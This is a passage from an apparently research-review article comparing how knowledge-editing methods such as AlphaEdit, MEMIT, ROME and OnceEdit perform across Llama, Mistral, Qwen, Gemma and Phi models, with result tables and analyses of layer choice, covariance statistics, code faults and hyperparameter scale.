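| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1 | 23.8 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
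| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

Single edits partly work on all three models, but Llama-2 and Mistral collapse when edits are applied in sequence. Neither value of L2 prevents this.

The same change of setting also has opposite effects on different models. Raising AlphaEdit's L2 setting from 1 to 10 lowers single-edit success by more than 20 points on Llama-3.1 and roughly doubles it on Mistral. The better value for Llama-3.1 also depends on the number of edits, with 1 working better for a single edit and 10 for a long sequence. Someone who tuned AlphaEdit on single edits to Llama-3.1 would therefore choose the value that works worse in practice.

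Ren and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit has a fundamental incompatibility or instability with these architectures. That seems too strong, because they tested only two values of one setting and did not vary the layers or the threshold. Their results also include a counterexample, since AlphaEdit kept 28.1% of its sequential edits on Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family as the one on which it scored zero.

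SCR, which puts retrieved facts in the prompt, varied much less between models. After all the zsRE edits, it reproduced 80.7% of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 84.4% on Llama-3.1 and 88.4% on Mistral. But a method that puts facts in the prompt can still depend on the model. IKE also works this way, and it scored 18% on Llama-2-Chat in *DyKnow*.

### Which newer models can AlphaEdit handle?

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests and added five models from four newer families. On the three original models, edit success was within two points of the published figures.

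The released code has settings only for the original models, so the researchers derived settings for the others from a rule of thumb, which was to edit feed-forward layers about 15% to 30% of the way through the network. They also adjusted the code to each model's layer names. They then made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows scores on the edited prompt.

| Model | CounterFact, before | CounterFact, after | zsRE, before | zsRE, after |
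|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 91.7 | 29.9 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 32.7 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 | 99.8 | 40.9 | 96.8 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8 | 45.3 | 10.9 | 0.4 |

AlphaEdit also works on Qwen2.5 and the small Llama models without elaborate tuning, but it fails badly on Gemma-2. Its CounterFact score there is 45.3%, which is no better than chance because the test only ranks two answers, and its zsRE score falls to almost zero.

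The Phi-3 result is less informative because the test hardly worked on the unedited model. Given "The capital of France is", Phi-3 assigned a probability of about 0.014% to Paris and 0.017% to Berlin, although it wrote fluent and accurate text when prompted with a subject's name. Because the test can't detect that Phi-3 knows the capital of France, it can't measure an edit to that fact. Suresh and Hariharan hypothesize that the architectures of Phi-3 and Gemma-2 break AlphaEdit's assumptions.

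Even where AlphaEdit's edits succeeded, the damage to general knowledge varied by model. Llama-3-8B scored 0.61 on the knowledge test MMLU before editing and 0.62 after 2,000 edits. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and 0.09 after 2,000, though 97.5% of its CounterFact edits still succeeded.

After 5,000 edits, all four models in this part of the study passed about 48% or 49% of the CounterFact tests, no better than chance, but after 10,000 edits GPT-J passed 97.8%. The dip may be partly an error in the evaluation, because damaged weights are unlikely to recover through 5,000 more edits and Llama-3-8B still scored 0.52 on MMLU after the first 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

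Prompt format affected the consistency score even when the edits were the same. This score compares what the model writes about a subject with reference text that fits the new fact. The standard test prompts the model with little more than the subject's name. Without their usual chat format, instruction-tuned models often stopped early or wrote nothing, which lowered their scores. Edit success was not affected because these tests calculate it from probabilities.

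### Llama models lose the edits, Qwen3 loses everything else

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, compared five older editors on three models. They used the editors' published configurations through the EasyEdit toolkit where it supported them, and averaged each result over three runs. The edit sequences contained 839 edits from CounterFact, 1,266 from KnowEdit and 1,301 from zsRE. An edit counted as successful only if the model's answer exactly matched the new one. Locality was the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

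On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the older weight editors failed to retain the edits. After editing with MEMIT, Llama-2 reproduced only 5.6% of the CounterFact edits and 14.4% of the zsRE edits, while Qwen3-8B reproduced 85.9% and 84.5%. With ROME, Qwen3 reproduced about 98% of the edits on every dataset, but at most a fifth of its unrelated answers stayed the same. MEMIT also changed unrelated answers on Qwen3, but fewer of them. Unlike ROME and MEMIT, MEND failed on Qwen3 as well.

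Neither Llama nor Qwen3 would be usable in practice after editing with ROME. The edits fail on Llama. They succeed on Qwen3 but also change its answers to most other questions, which measuring edit success alone would not reveal.

AlphaEdit's results vary across models in a different way. On Llama-2 it kept 97.7% of the zsRE edits and all of the unrelated answers. On Llama-3.1 it kept 99.4% of the edits but only 52.7% of the unrelated answers, and on Qwen3 both the edits and the unrelated answers suffered.

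The results of ALOE, the method that Li, Xu and Xu propose, varied far less between models. ALOE adds a set of small updates to one feed-forward layer, each with a gate that opens only if the layer's input resembles the edited question. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, it reproduced between 95.5% and 99.9% of the edits and kept at least 98.1% of unrelated answers. But the gates rarely open for a rephrased question, so ALOE answered only 22% to 47% of paraphrases correctly, while AlphaEdit reached 89% on zsRE with Llama-2. ALOE is therefore consistent across models partly because it has so little effect beyond the exact wording of the edit.

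### The same architecture with different training

Architecture doesn't explain all of the variation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B, but DeepSeek trained it further on a larger model's worked reasoning so that it writes out a chain of thought before answering. Ren and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make sequential zsRE edits to this model and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then averaged reliability, generalization, locality and portability. The average was 24.2 for the DeepSeek model and 35.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

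The gap on zsRE would probably be wider if both models had received the same number of edits. The reasoning model's reliability scores are all whole numbers, which suggests that it received only 100 edits, while Llama-3.1's 35.5 comes from the full set. Llama-3.1 averaged about 43 after 50 edits and about 45 after 200. On WikiData-counterfact, the two models had almost the same average, 16.3 and 16.4, although the reasoning model apparently received fewer edits there too. The gap between the models therefore varies by dataset.

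The reasoning model used new facts much more reliably when they were in its prompt than when they were edited into its weights. With SCR, a retrieval method, it gave the new answer for 90% of the zsRE edits, compared with 46% with AlphaEdit.

Four published transcripts suggest why the edits often fail. In each one the edited answer appears at the start of the reasoning, and the model then argues itself out of it:

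- One edit changed the constellation of the star Tau Herculis to "Hornax". The model decided that Hornax must be the name of the star and returned to the old answer, Hercules.
- Another made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with Dagobert, rejected him and settled on Clovis I, who was neither the old answer nor the new one.
- A third made Darius III the spouse of Atreus. The model first repeated this, then pointed out that no historical record supports it.
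- The fourth gave Kanye West a child named William Walker Scranton. The model lost track of the question and wrote about a film role instead.

Ren and colleagues don't report how common each kind of failure is. All four edits are also false, and three of them are absurd. A model that checks its answer could reject Dagobert because he conflicts with what it has learned about the Frankish kings. A real change of prime minister would be more plausible, but it would still conflict with what the model had learned about the previous one. These transcripts don't show whether the model would give the new name or the old one.

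Instruction tuning seems to make a model more robust to editing. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and tracked their scores on general tests such as MMLU and grade-school mathematics. The instruction-tuned versions lost their abilities more slowly, most clearly with MEMIT. In the Pythia family (160 million to 12 billion parameters), larger models also held up better under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT. These models are old, and the tests measured damage to general abilities, not whether the new facts stayed in place.

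### Does MEMIT work on Mistral?

Two studies seem to contradict each other about how well MEMIT works on Mistral. In Mousavi and colleagues' test of outdated facts, MEMIT broke Mistral-Instruct, which then produced only special tokens. In the Mirage study, MEMIT's single edits on Mistral succeeded 85.0% of the time under the usual scoring and 56.3% under realistic scoring, and 93.5% of unrelated answers stayed the same. Both studies used EasyEdit, but they differed in nearly everything else.

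| | Mousavi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Mistral 7B | Instruct | base |
| Edits in the model when tested | 41, made in one batch | 1 |
| Settings | defaults for the base version | EasyEdit, on the base version |
| Facts | outdated answers about prominent subjects | trivia and search questions the model got wrong |
| Test prompt | mostly unfinished sentences | a question, with an instruction in the realistic test |
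| MEMIT's success | 0% | 85.0% or 56.3%, depending on the scoring |

The scoring can't explain the zero, because a model that outputs only special tokens fails any test. The choice of facts probably doesn't explain it either, since IKE did well on the same facts.

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral share an architecture, and MEMIT can edit the base version, so the architecture isn't the obstacle either. Instruction tuning doesn't make Mistral uneditable, since AlphaEdit's single edits on Mistral-Instruct succeeded up to 47.5% of the time. Li, Liu and colleagues' results also count against the idea that instruction-tuned models are generally more fragile.

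The remaining possible explanations are the number of edits and the settings. After 1,000 sequential edits on base Mistral, MEMIT's success fell to 5.8% under the usual scoring and 0.2% under realistic scoring. But 41 edits in one batch is a small number for MEMIT, which handled slightly larger batches on GPT-J and Llama-2-Chat in the same study. Li, Liu and colleagues saw a similar symptom only after 10,000 sequential edits, when edited models returned empty strings or random characters for any input.

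A mismatch between the settings and the Instruct version therefore seems the most likely explanation. It would also help explain why ROME scored zero on the same model. But nobody has tested this directly, and a software fault could produce the same result. A small experiment could test it by running MEMIT with one edit and with 41 edits on both versions of Mistral, using settings and key statistics made for each version.

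Until then, the *DyKnow* result shows only that this installation of MEMIT, with these defaults, destroyed Mistral-Instruct, not that MEMIT can't edit Mistral. The Mirage result is also limited, since 85% for single edits doesn't establish how the base version would handle 41 edits at once.

### Differences between models, or between implementations?

Other results resemble those for Mistral. The table compares edit success on zsRE after a full sequence of edits, using two studies that rely mainly on EasyEdit.

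| Method and model | Li, Xu and Xu | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 69.5% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-2 7B | 97.7% | 0.0% (Chat version) |
| ROME, Qwen3 | 98.1% (8B) | 0.1% (14B) |

The first row is the best comparison because it uses the same model. Ren and colleagues' percentages are also consistent with a set of 1,301 edits, the number Li, Xu and Xu used. The remaining 30-point difference must come from the settings, the software or the scoring. Scoring may explain part of it, because Ren and colleagues' judge can reject a response that starts correctly but then goes wrong.

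Scoring is a less likely explanation for the other two rows, because a model that gives the exact answer 98% of the time should not score zero with a judge. The models in each pair differ in size or chat training but come from the same family, and neither difference would normally reduce a score from almost perfect to zero. Batch size might also explain the AlphaEdit result, since the original tests apply 100 edits at a time, while Ren and colleagues apply them one at a time.

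The two studies' results even differ on which model suits GRACE better. Li, Xu and Xu found that it kept its edits only on Llama-2, but Ren and colleagues found that it scored higher on Llama-3.1 (60.3%) than on Llama-2-Chat (49.0%).

Software can also change a result within one study. On WikiData-counterfact, AlphaEdit kept 30.5% of its sequential edits on Llama-3.1 in Ren and colleagues' main test, which used EasyEdit, but at most 19.8% with the original code. Suresh and Hariharan first got scores near zero on Gemma-2, partly because of a bug in their test that could have been mistaken for a property of the model. Gemma-2's tokenizer adds a marker to the start of every string, and the test scored that marker instead of the answer. Fixing the bug raised the CounterFact score, but the edits still failed.

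The researchers also obtained a consistency score of 3.4 for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, where the original paper reports 32.4. The unedited model scored 3.6 with the same code, so the score was already low before any edit. They traced part of the problem to the function that generates text. Replacing it brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. The researchers could not determine whether the code or the editing was responsible.

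Comparisons between models are therefore most trustworthy within a single study that uses the same code, edits and scoring. Several of these comparisons find large differences, such as AlphaEdit's success on Qwen2.5 and failure on Gemma-2. But the same code can still run with settings that suit one model better than another. Llama-3-8B has a settings file from AlphaEdit's inventors, while the settings for Gemma-2 came from a rule of thumb. None of these studies put equal effort into tuning the editor for every model, as a fair test would, so part of the apparent difference between models may be due to tuning.

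## Why can a method tuned on one model fail on another?

Developing an editing method on one model involves choosing which layers to change, which statistics to use, and how large each change may be. Any of these choices can be wrong for another model. The evidence is strongest for two causes of failure, the text used to compute the key covariance and a fault in ROME's code, because researchers changed each one separately and reran the edits. For the other possible causes, the evidence comes mostly from comparing models that differ in many ways.

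### The wrong layer

If models store facts at different depths, an editor with copied layer numbers may change the wrong place. Causal tracing is supposed to find the right one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it does. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and then used ROME to edit it at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

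$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

At ROME's default layer, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, trace strength and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Layer choice matters less than the 94.7% figure suggests. ROME's average success rate was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from that layer. Because nearly every edit succeeded at the other layers, there was also little variation there for causal tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and edit success with other editors, measures, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task that copies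 the conditions of causal tracing, with noise on the subject and the correct answer as the target. Tracing predicted some of the success on that task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch when they edited GPT-2 XL's judgements of plausibility, such as whether a tree can kick a ball. For edits at the sentence's object, tracing on one dataset peaked at layer 12, but the best layers in their search were 3 to 5.

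Newer models give very different traces. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and chose six neighbouring layers to edit in each.

| Model | Number of layers | Strongest layer | Layers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32 | 4 | 2–7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 4 | 3–8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 32 | 11 | 8–13 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 32 | 12 | 9–14 |
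| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 8 | 6–11 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 36 | 14 | 12–17 |

The layers chosen for Llama-3.1-Instruct and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 don't overlap. Instruction tuning also seems to move Qwen3's strongest effect from layer 8 to layer 14. However, both versions of Qwen3 have strong effects at both layers, and fewer than half of the 100 prompts were usable for either version.

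Whether these differences matter for editing is less clear. Suresh and Hariharan's rule of thumb in their AlphaEdit study is to edit 15% to 30% of the way through the network. In Qwen3-8B, that means about layers 5 to 11, which are outside the traced range. The same rule worked very well on Qwen2.5-3B. Editing a very late layer can ruin an edit, but a moderate error in depth seems unlikely to cause a score of zero. Trying several layers is a safer way to choose where to edit than tracing alone.

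### The text behind the key covariance

Researchers usually estimate the key covariance from Wikipedia, which contains little code or step-by-step arithmetic. Directions that matter mainly for those tasks can therefore look unused, so the editing method limits changes to them less.

Kwon and colleagues tested this by changing only the text used to estimate each model's covariance matrix. For each model, they estimated one matrix from 100,000 Wikipedia articles and another from 100,000 samples that the model wrote itself. They started each sample with a random vocabulary token because otherwise more than half of OLMo-2's samples opened with the marker for an assistant's reply, and the text was too uniform.

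They then made CounterFact edits and measured how much of six abilities remained, including general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The table gives the harmonic mean of the six scores, which falls sharply if any one of them collapses.

| Abilities kept | OLMo-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| AlphaEdit, batch of 10,000, Wikipedia | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
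| AlphaEdit, batch of 10,000, own text | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 in sequence, Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 in sequence, own text | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| MEMIT, batch of 1,000, Wikipedia | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| MEMIT, batch of 1,000, own text | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The text used to compute AlphaEdit's matrix made almost no difference on OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 but a large one on Qwen3. Across batches of 5,000 to 20,000 edits, Qwen3 scored between 0.1 and 0.2 with Wikipedia and around 0.6 with its own text. Most of the loss was in mathematics and programming. Qwen3 solved 88.2% of a set of grade-school math problems before editing. After the batch of 10,000 edits, it solved 2.6% with the Wikipedia matrix and 75.9% with the matrix from its own text.

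This is the best evidence for any of the causes, because the model, the editor and the edits stayed the same. After 5,000 sequential edits with the Wikipedia matrix, 81.4% had succeeded on Qwen3 and 82.9% on Llama-3.1, but only Qwen3 had lost its other abilities. The result therefore can't be explained by more edits succeeding on Qwen3.

It is unclear why Qwen3 is so much more sensitive. Kwon and colleagues argue that instruction tuning moves a model away from its pretraining text, so no outside collection fits it well. As evidence, they show that Wikipedia is three to four times as far from OLMo-2's instruction-tuning data as OLMo-2's own samples are. But OLMo-2 lost almost nothing under AlphaEdit, so this distance can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is AlphaEdit's null-space threshold, because new text changes the eigenvalues of the matrix and therefore how many directions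 the method treats as free.

The subject matter of the text may not explain everything either. With 2,000 MEMIT edits on OLMo-2, replacing the usual Wikipedia articles with a sample of the model's training data raised the mathematics score from 35.2% to 48.5% and the programming score from 14.0% to 23.8%. A different copy of Wikipedia raised mathematics only to 37.8%, as expected, but it raised programming to 23.2%. The programming test has just 164 problems, so part of that rise could be luck.

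A poor covariance matrix mainly explains why edits damage the rest of a model, not why the edits themselves fail, since most of Qwen3's edits succeeded with either text.

### Two kinds of key in ROME's code

Some ROME failures come from the software. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) looked for the cause of "disabling edits", single edits that can leave a model repeating only one word. They found no reason for these failures in ROME's mathematics, but they did find that its code doesn't compute the published formula.

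ROME should use one key for the subject throughout, the average $\bar k$ over several random openings. The code uses $\bar k$ in some places and $k_u$, the key from the prompt without any opening, in others:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^{T}}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^{T}k_u}.$$

The denominator is always positive when the same key is used in both places, but two different keys can bring it close to zero, which makes the weight change huge. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the denominator was 1.25. It would be 0.1 if the prompt without an opening gave the key $(2, -0.4)$ instead of $(1, 1)$.

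The fix is to use the same kind of key everywhere. R-ROME uses the averaged key, and p-ROME uses the plain one. The table shows pass rates on GPT-J after 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits.

| Passed (%) | Original ROME | R-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 62.4 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Paraphrase | 59.1 | 96.2 | 94.1 |
| Neighbours | 52.1 | 59.5 | 52.6 |

The edits worked after the repair, but accuracy on neighbouring subjects stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli also note that the model still degrades gradually over a long sequence of edits.

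*The Fall of ROME: Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces the worst cases to subjects at the very start of a prompt. A transformer represents the first token very differently from later ones. A random opening moves the subject to a later position, so the averaged key $\bar k$ ends up far from $k_u$. Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse, but the edit then fails on the plain prompt, where the subject comes first again. When the test prompt was also given a random opening, these edits succeeded 100% of the time on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On paraphrases, they still succeeded only 16.9% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 32.9% on GPT-J.

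The fault can make the same code behave differently on different models because some tokenizers put a start marker before every text, so the subject is never the first token, while others don't. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single ROME edit could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, above 1,000 in each of three models. The first-token fault doesn't explain the failures in one of them, Llama-2-7B. R-ROME, the repaired version, made 5,000 edits to GPT-J without a collapse, but on Llama-2-7B it failed within about 250 edits in Thede and colleagues' test. That test used real facts and different scoring, but a fall to almost zero so early suggests that ROME has some other problem on Llama-2.

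### Interference that grows faster in some models

Even with consistent keys, every edit can affect the keys of other edits. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, measure this by writing the weight change for one fact as $\Delta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i^{T}$. The vector $\beta_i$ determines which keys trigger the edit, and $\alpha_i$ is what the edit adds to the output. For the key $k_e$ of edit $e$, the interference after $T$ edits is

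$$\Big\|\sum_{i\le T}\Delta_i k_e\Big\|^2 - \|\Delta_e k_e\|^2.$$

Interference between edits grows when one subject's key triggers edits meant for other subjects, and when the vectors added by different edits point in similar directions. AlphaEdit reduces this false triggering compared with MEMIT but doesn't reduce the overlap between vectors. DeltaEdit therefore restricts new edits to directions that earlier edits haven't used, once the accumulated change passes a moving threshold.

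In tests on CounterFact, editing success fell slowly at first as interference rose, then steeply. MEMIT's interference on Llama-3-8B was so large that Cao and colleagues left it out of a chart that includes MEMIT on GPT-2 XL. This is consistent with a model-specific failure, but the comparison is rough because interference is measured as a squared length, so a model with longer internal vectors gets a higher number even if the harm is the same. Interference also rises with the number of edits, as dimensional collapse does, so it is hard to tell what causes the drop in success.

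### Settings that assume a certain scale

Some settings depend much more than others on the size of a model's internal vectors.

MEMIT's $\lambda$ is fairly safe to carry from one model to another. It multiplies the key covariance, so if all keys become ten times as long, the new and old terms in the formula grow by the same factor and the edit has the same effect. The number of dimensions matters more. Kwon and colleagues used $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for all three of their models, whose keys have between 11,008 and 14,336 dimensions. By the earlier formula, an ordinary key would get a similar share of its requested change on each model, with 42% on OLMo-2, 45% on Qwen3 and 49% on Llama-3.1.

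AlphaEdit's L2 coefficient $L$ is more exposed, because it multiplies the identity matrix and so doesn't adjust to the keys. For a first edit, the share of the requested change that AlphaEdit carries out is

$$\frac{a}{L + a}, \qquad a = \|Pk\|^2,$$

where $Pk$ is the part of the key that lies in the free directions. With $L = 10$ and $a = 1$, the edit gets 9% of its change. If the key is ten times as long, $a$ is 100 and the share is 91%. The null-space threshold has the same weakness. Kwon and colleagues chose it separately for each model, from values between 0.0005 and 0.02.

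A larger coefficient $L$ always makes a first edit smaller. When Ren and colleagues raised $L$, AlphaEdit's single-edit success fell on Llama-3.1, which is consistent with the edits becoming too small. Success rose on Mistral, so the edits there were probably too large at the lower setting.

A fine-tuning learning rate that works for one model can also be wrong for another. *One for All* (2025) applied the fine-tuning method FT-L to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with the same learning rate and layer. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, Mistral kept 99% of its answers to unrelated prompts and Llama-2 kept only 18%, even though more of the edits had succeeded on Mistral. One learning rate clearly didn't suit both models, but other differences between them could have contributed to the gap.

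No experiment here isolates the effect of scale, though one would be easy to run. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models form each key by multiplying two vectors, one of which acts as a gate. Multiplying the matrix that produces the other vector by ten, and dividing $W$ by ten, would make the keys ten times as long without changing the model's answers. ROME and MEMIT should be unaffected if the covariance is measured again. If AlphaEdit or fine-tuning then failed with its old settings, scale would have to be the reason.

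### Tokens, chat format and instruction tuning

The first-token experiment is also the clearest evidence that a prompt's format matters. The edited weights were the same in both tests, but the edits worked only when other text came before the subject. Although the effect is smaller for most subjects, a chat template puts several tokens before every question, so the subject's key may differ somewhat from the one used to make the edit on plain text.

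Tokenization can also break the test instead of the edit, as it did at first on Gemma-2. The same may have happened with Phi-3, which seemed unable to name the capital of France. Suresh and Hariharan suspect Phi-3's architecture, but their diagnostics suggest a simpler explanation, an extra space in the expected answer. They list the tokens for "Paris" as 29871 and 3681. In the Llama-2 vocabulary, on which Phi-3's is based, 29871 is a lone space and 3681 is "Paris" with a space already attached. If the test required both tokens, it required two spaces before "Paris", which a model would hardly ever write. Phi-3's score would then be no evidence about AlphaEdit.

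In Li, Liu and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned versions held up better than the base ones. Instruction tuning could still plausibly affect whether a method works by changing the prompts a model expects, the text that best represents its keys, or the layers that respond most strongly. The tracing results for Qwen3 fit the last of these explanations.

### Structural differences

Gemma-2 has an extra step that GPT-J and Llama lack. It normalizes the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden state:

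$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(Wk).$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, so an editing method that computes the change needed in the hidden state and adds it to $Wk$ before normalization will not produce that change. If an edit makes $Wk$ ten times as long, the normalization shrinks everything in it tenfold, including what it already contained about the subject.

If an edit leaves $Wk$ unchanged for an old key, the normalized output is unchanged too. This step should therefore interfere with storing new facts but not with keeping old ones, contrary to Suresh and Hariharan's argument that it also undermines AlphaEdit's protection of old knowledge.

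Normalizing the feed-forward output probably doesn't explain the failure on Gemma-2 on its own. OLMo-2 also normalizes this output before adding it, and AlphaEdit works on that model. After 1,000 sequential edits in Kwon and colleagues' test, 71.8% had succeeded on OLMo-2 and 69.0% on Llama-3.1. Gemma-2 also has fewer parameters, and its settings came from a rule of thumb. Both remain possible causes that need to be ruled out.

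Phi-3 stores together some matrices that Llama keeps separate, but this shouldn't make a fact harder to edit. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the layout changes the geometry of Phi-3's keys. However, storing two matrices side by side gives the same results as storing them apart, and the matrix that AlphaEdit changes remains separate in Phi-3. The layout can cause errors in software that looks for a matrix by name. Gated layers aren't an obstacle, since AlphaEdit works on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, which both have them.

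Mixture-of-experts models could be harder to edit. A router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts, so no single matrix $W$ handles every mention of a subject. A paraphrase might go to an expert without the edit, and each expert would need its own key covariance, estimated from only the tokens it receives. The models compared in this section all send every token through the same networks, so this remains a prediction.

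### Measuring the statistics again

The most direct remedy is to estimate the covariance from text the model itself generates, as Kwon and colleagues do. Generating the text takes about two hours per model, and computing the matrix takes another 15 minutes. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit can use the matrix without other changes.

Using the model's own text instead of Wikipedia has a large benefit on Qwen3, but after 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits, all three models gave a smaller share of correct answers about neighbouring subjects with their own text than with Wikipedia. On Qwen3, the share was 36.9% with its own text and 57.3% with Wikipedia. This makes sense if Wikipedia is better at protecting encyclopedic facts and worse at protecting everything else. Someone updating facts needs to protect both, so a mixture of the two texts would be worth testing.

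New statistics also can't fix an editor that changes the model too much. After a batch of 5,000 MEMIT edits, Llama-3.1 solved almost none of the mathematics problems, whichever of the two texts the statistics came from.

### Tuning on held-out edits

Many editing studies choose their settings on the same edits they report, which can make a method look easier to reuse than it is. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues instead chose settings on one set of edits and applied them unchanged to another. On GPT-2 XL, they compared an extended version of MEMIT with fine-tuning, using two sets of plausibility judgements. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both kinds of error in true-or-false answers.

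| F1 (%) | First dataset, tuning edits | First dataset, new edits | Second dataset, tuning edits | Second dataset, new edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 77.1 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| Extended MEMIT | 95.1 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2 | 56.9 | 85.7 | 48.0 |

MEMIT's settings carried over well. Fine-tuning did almost as well as MEMIT on the edits used for tuning, but on new edits it left the model worse than before. On the first dataset, fine-tuning corrected 98.9% of the wrong answers but made 55.3% of the right ones wrong.

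This supports tuning a method on held-out edits, but only if the later edits are to the same model. Tracing identified different layers even in two sizes of GPT-2. For edits at the subject on the first dataset, the strongest layer was layer 8 of 36 in GPT-2 Large and layer 5 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. The number of tuning edits should also match the number intended in use, as AlphaEdit's results on Llama-3.1 showed.

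### Editing one small model for many large ones

OnceEdit, the method in *One for All*, avoids editing the large models. It works in four steps:

1. It fine-tunes a small model, TinyLlama, on the new facts.
2. It trains a special token in the small model to estimate whether a question concerns one of the edits, which gives a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
3. While a large model writes an answer, it mixes the two models' predictions for the next token, with weight $\alpha$ for the small model and $1-\alpha$ for the large one. Because their vocabularies differ, it first translates both predictions into a common form based on tokens they share.
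4. It converts the most likely result back into the large model's vocabulary.

The table shows results for batches of 1,000 edits, scored with teacher forcing.

| Edited prompt (%) | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, zsRE | 78 | 91 | 98 |
| OnceEdit, zsRE | 99 | 95 | 84 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 95 | 78 | 99 |
| OnceEdit, CounterFact | 99 | 94 | 94 |

OnceEdit's results vary much less between models than MEMIT's on CounterFact, but only slightly less on zsRE. How well its mixing step works also depends on the model. An earlier version started from the large model's prediction when converting the result back, and its edits succeeded 88% of the time with Llama-2 but 20% with GPT-J. Starting from zero and keeping only the most likely token raised GPT-J's success rate to 84%.

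The researchers also connected OnceEdit to four newer models and had them generate their own answers after 200 edits. On zsRE, it succeeded on 90% to 93% of edits with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on 74% with Llama-3-70B. On CounterFact, however, only 16% to 25% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, so the special token often fails to separate such questions from those about an edit.

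OnceEdit removes the need to find layers and statistics for each large model, and connecting another model takes only about as much computation as generating 700 to 1,000 tokens. But every answer then needs two models, and the old fact stays in the large one. The tests used only synthetic edits made in one batch, so it is still unknown whether OnceEdit could keep several models up to date over months of real changes.

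### An experiment that could isolate the cause

A fair comparison would start with real-world changes that every model gets wrong, so that all of them receive the same edits. It would include base and instruction-tuned versions of each model and use each model's normal prompt format. The models would write complete answers, and one judge would score them all. Every combination of model and editor would get the same number of tuning attempts on the same held-out edits. Each attempt would apply as many edits as the final test.

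The researchers would then run each editor on every model, using the settings tuned for each of the other models. Suppose an editor scores 80% on Llama with Llama's settings, 30% on Qwen with Llama's settings and 75% on Qwen with its own. Most of the failure on Qwen would come from the settings. If the editor still scored 30% on Qwen after being tuned as thoroughly for Qwen as for Llama, the cause would more likely be the model itself or the way the editor's code handles it.

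Researchers could identify the setting responsible by starting from the failing combination and correcting one thing at a time: the layers, the covariance text, the threshold, the learning rate or the prompt format. They would also need to test the most important pairs, because some causes may only matter together. For example, a new covariance matrix can require a new threshold. For each run, they should report edit success, results on paraphrases, answers to unrelated questions and general abilities, since a setting that makes the edits succeed can still damage the rest of the model.
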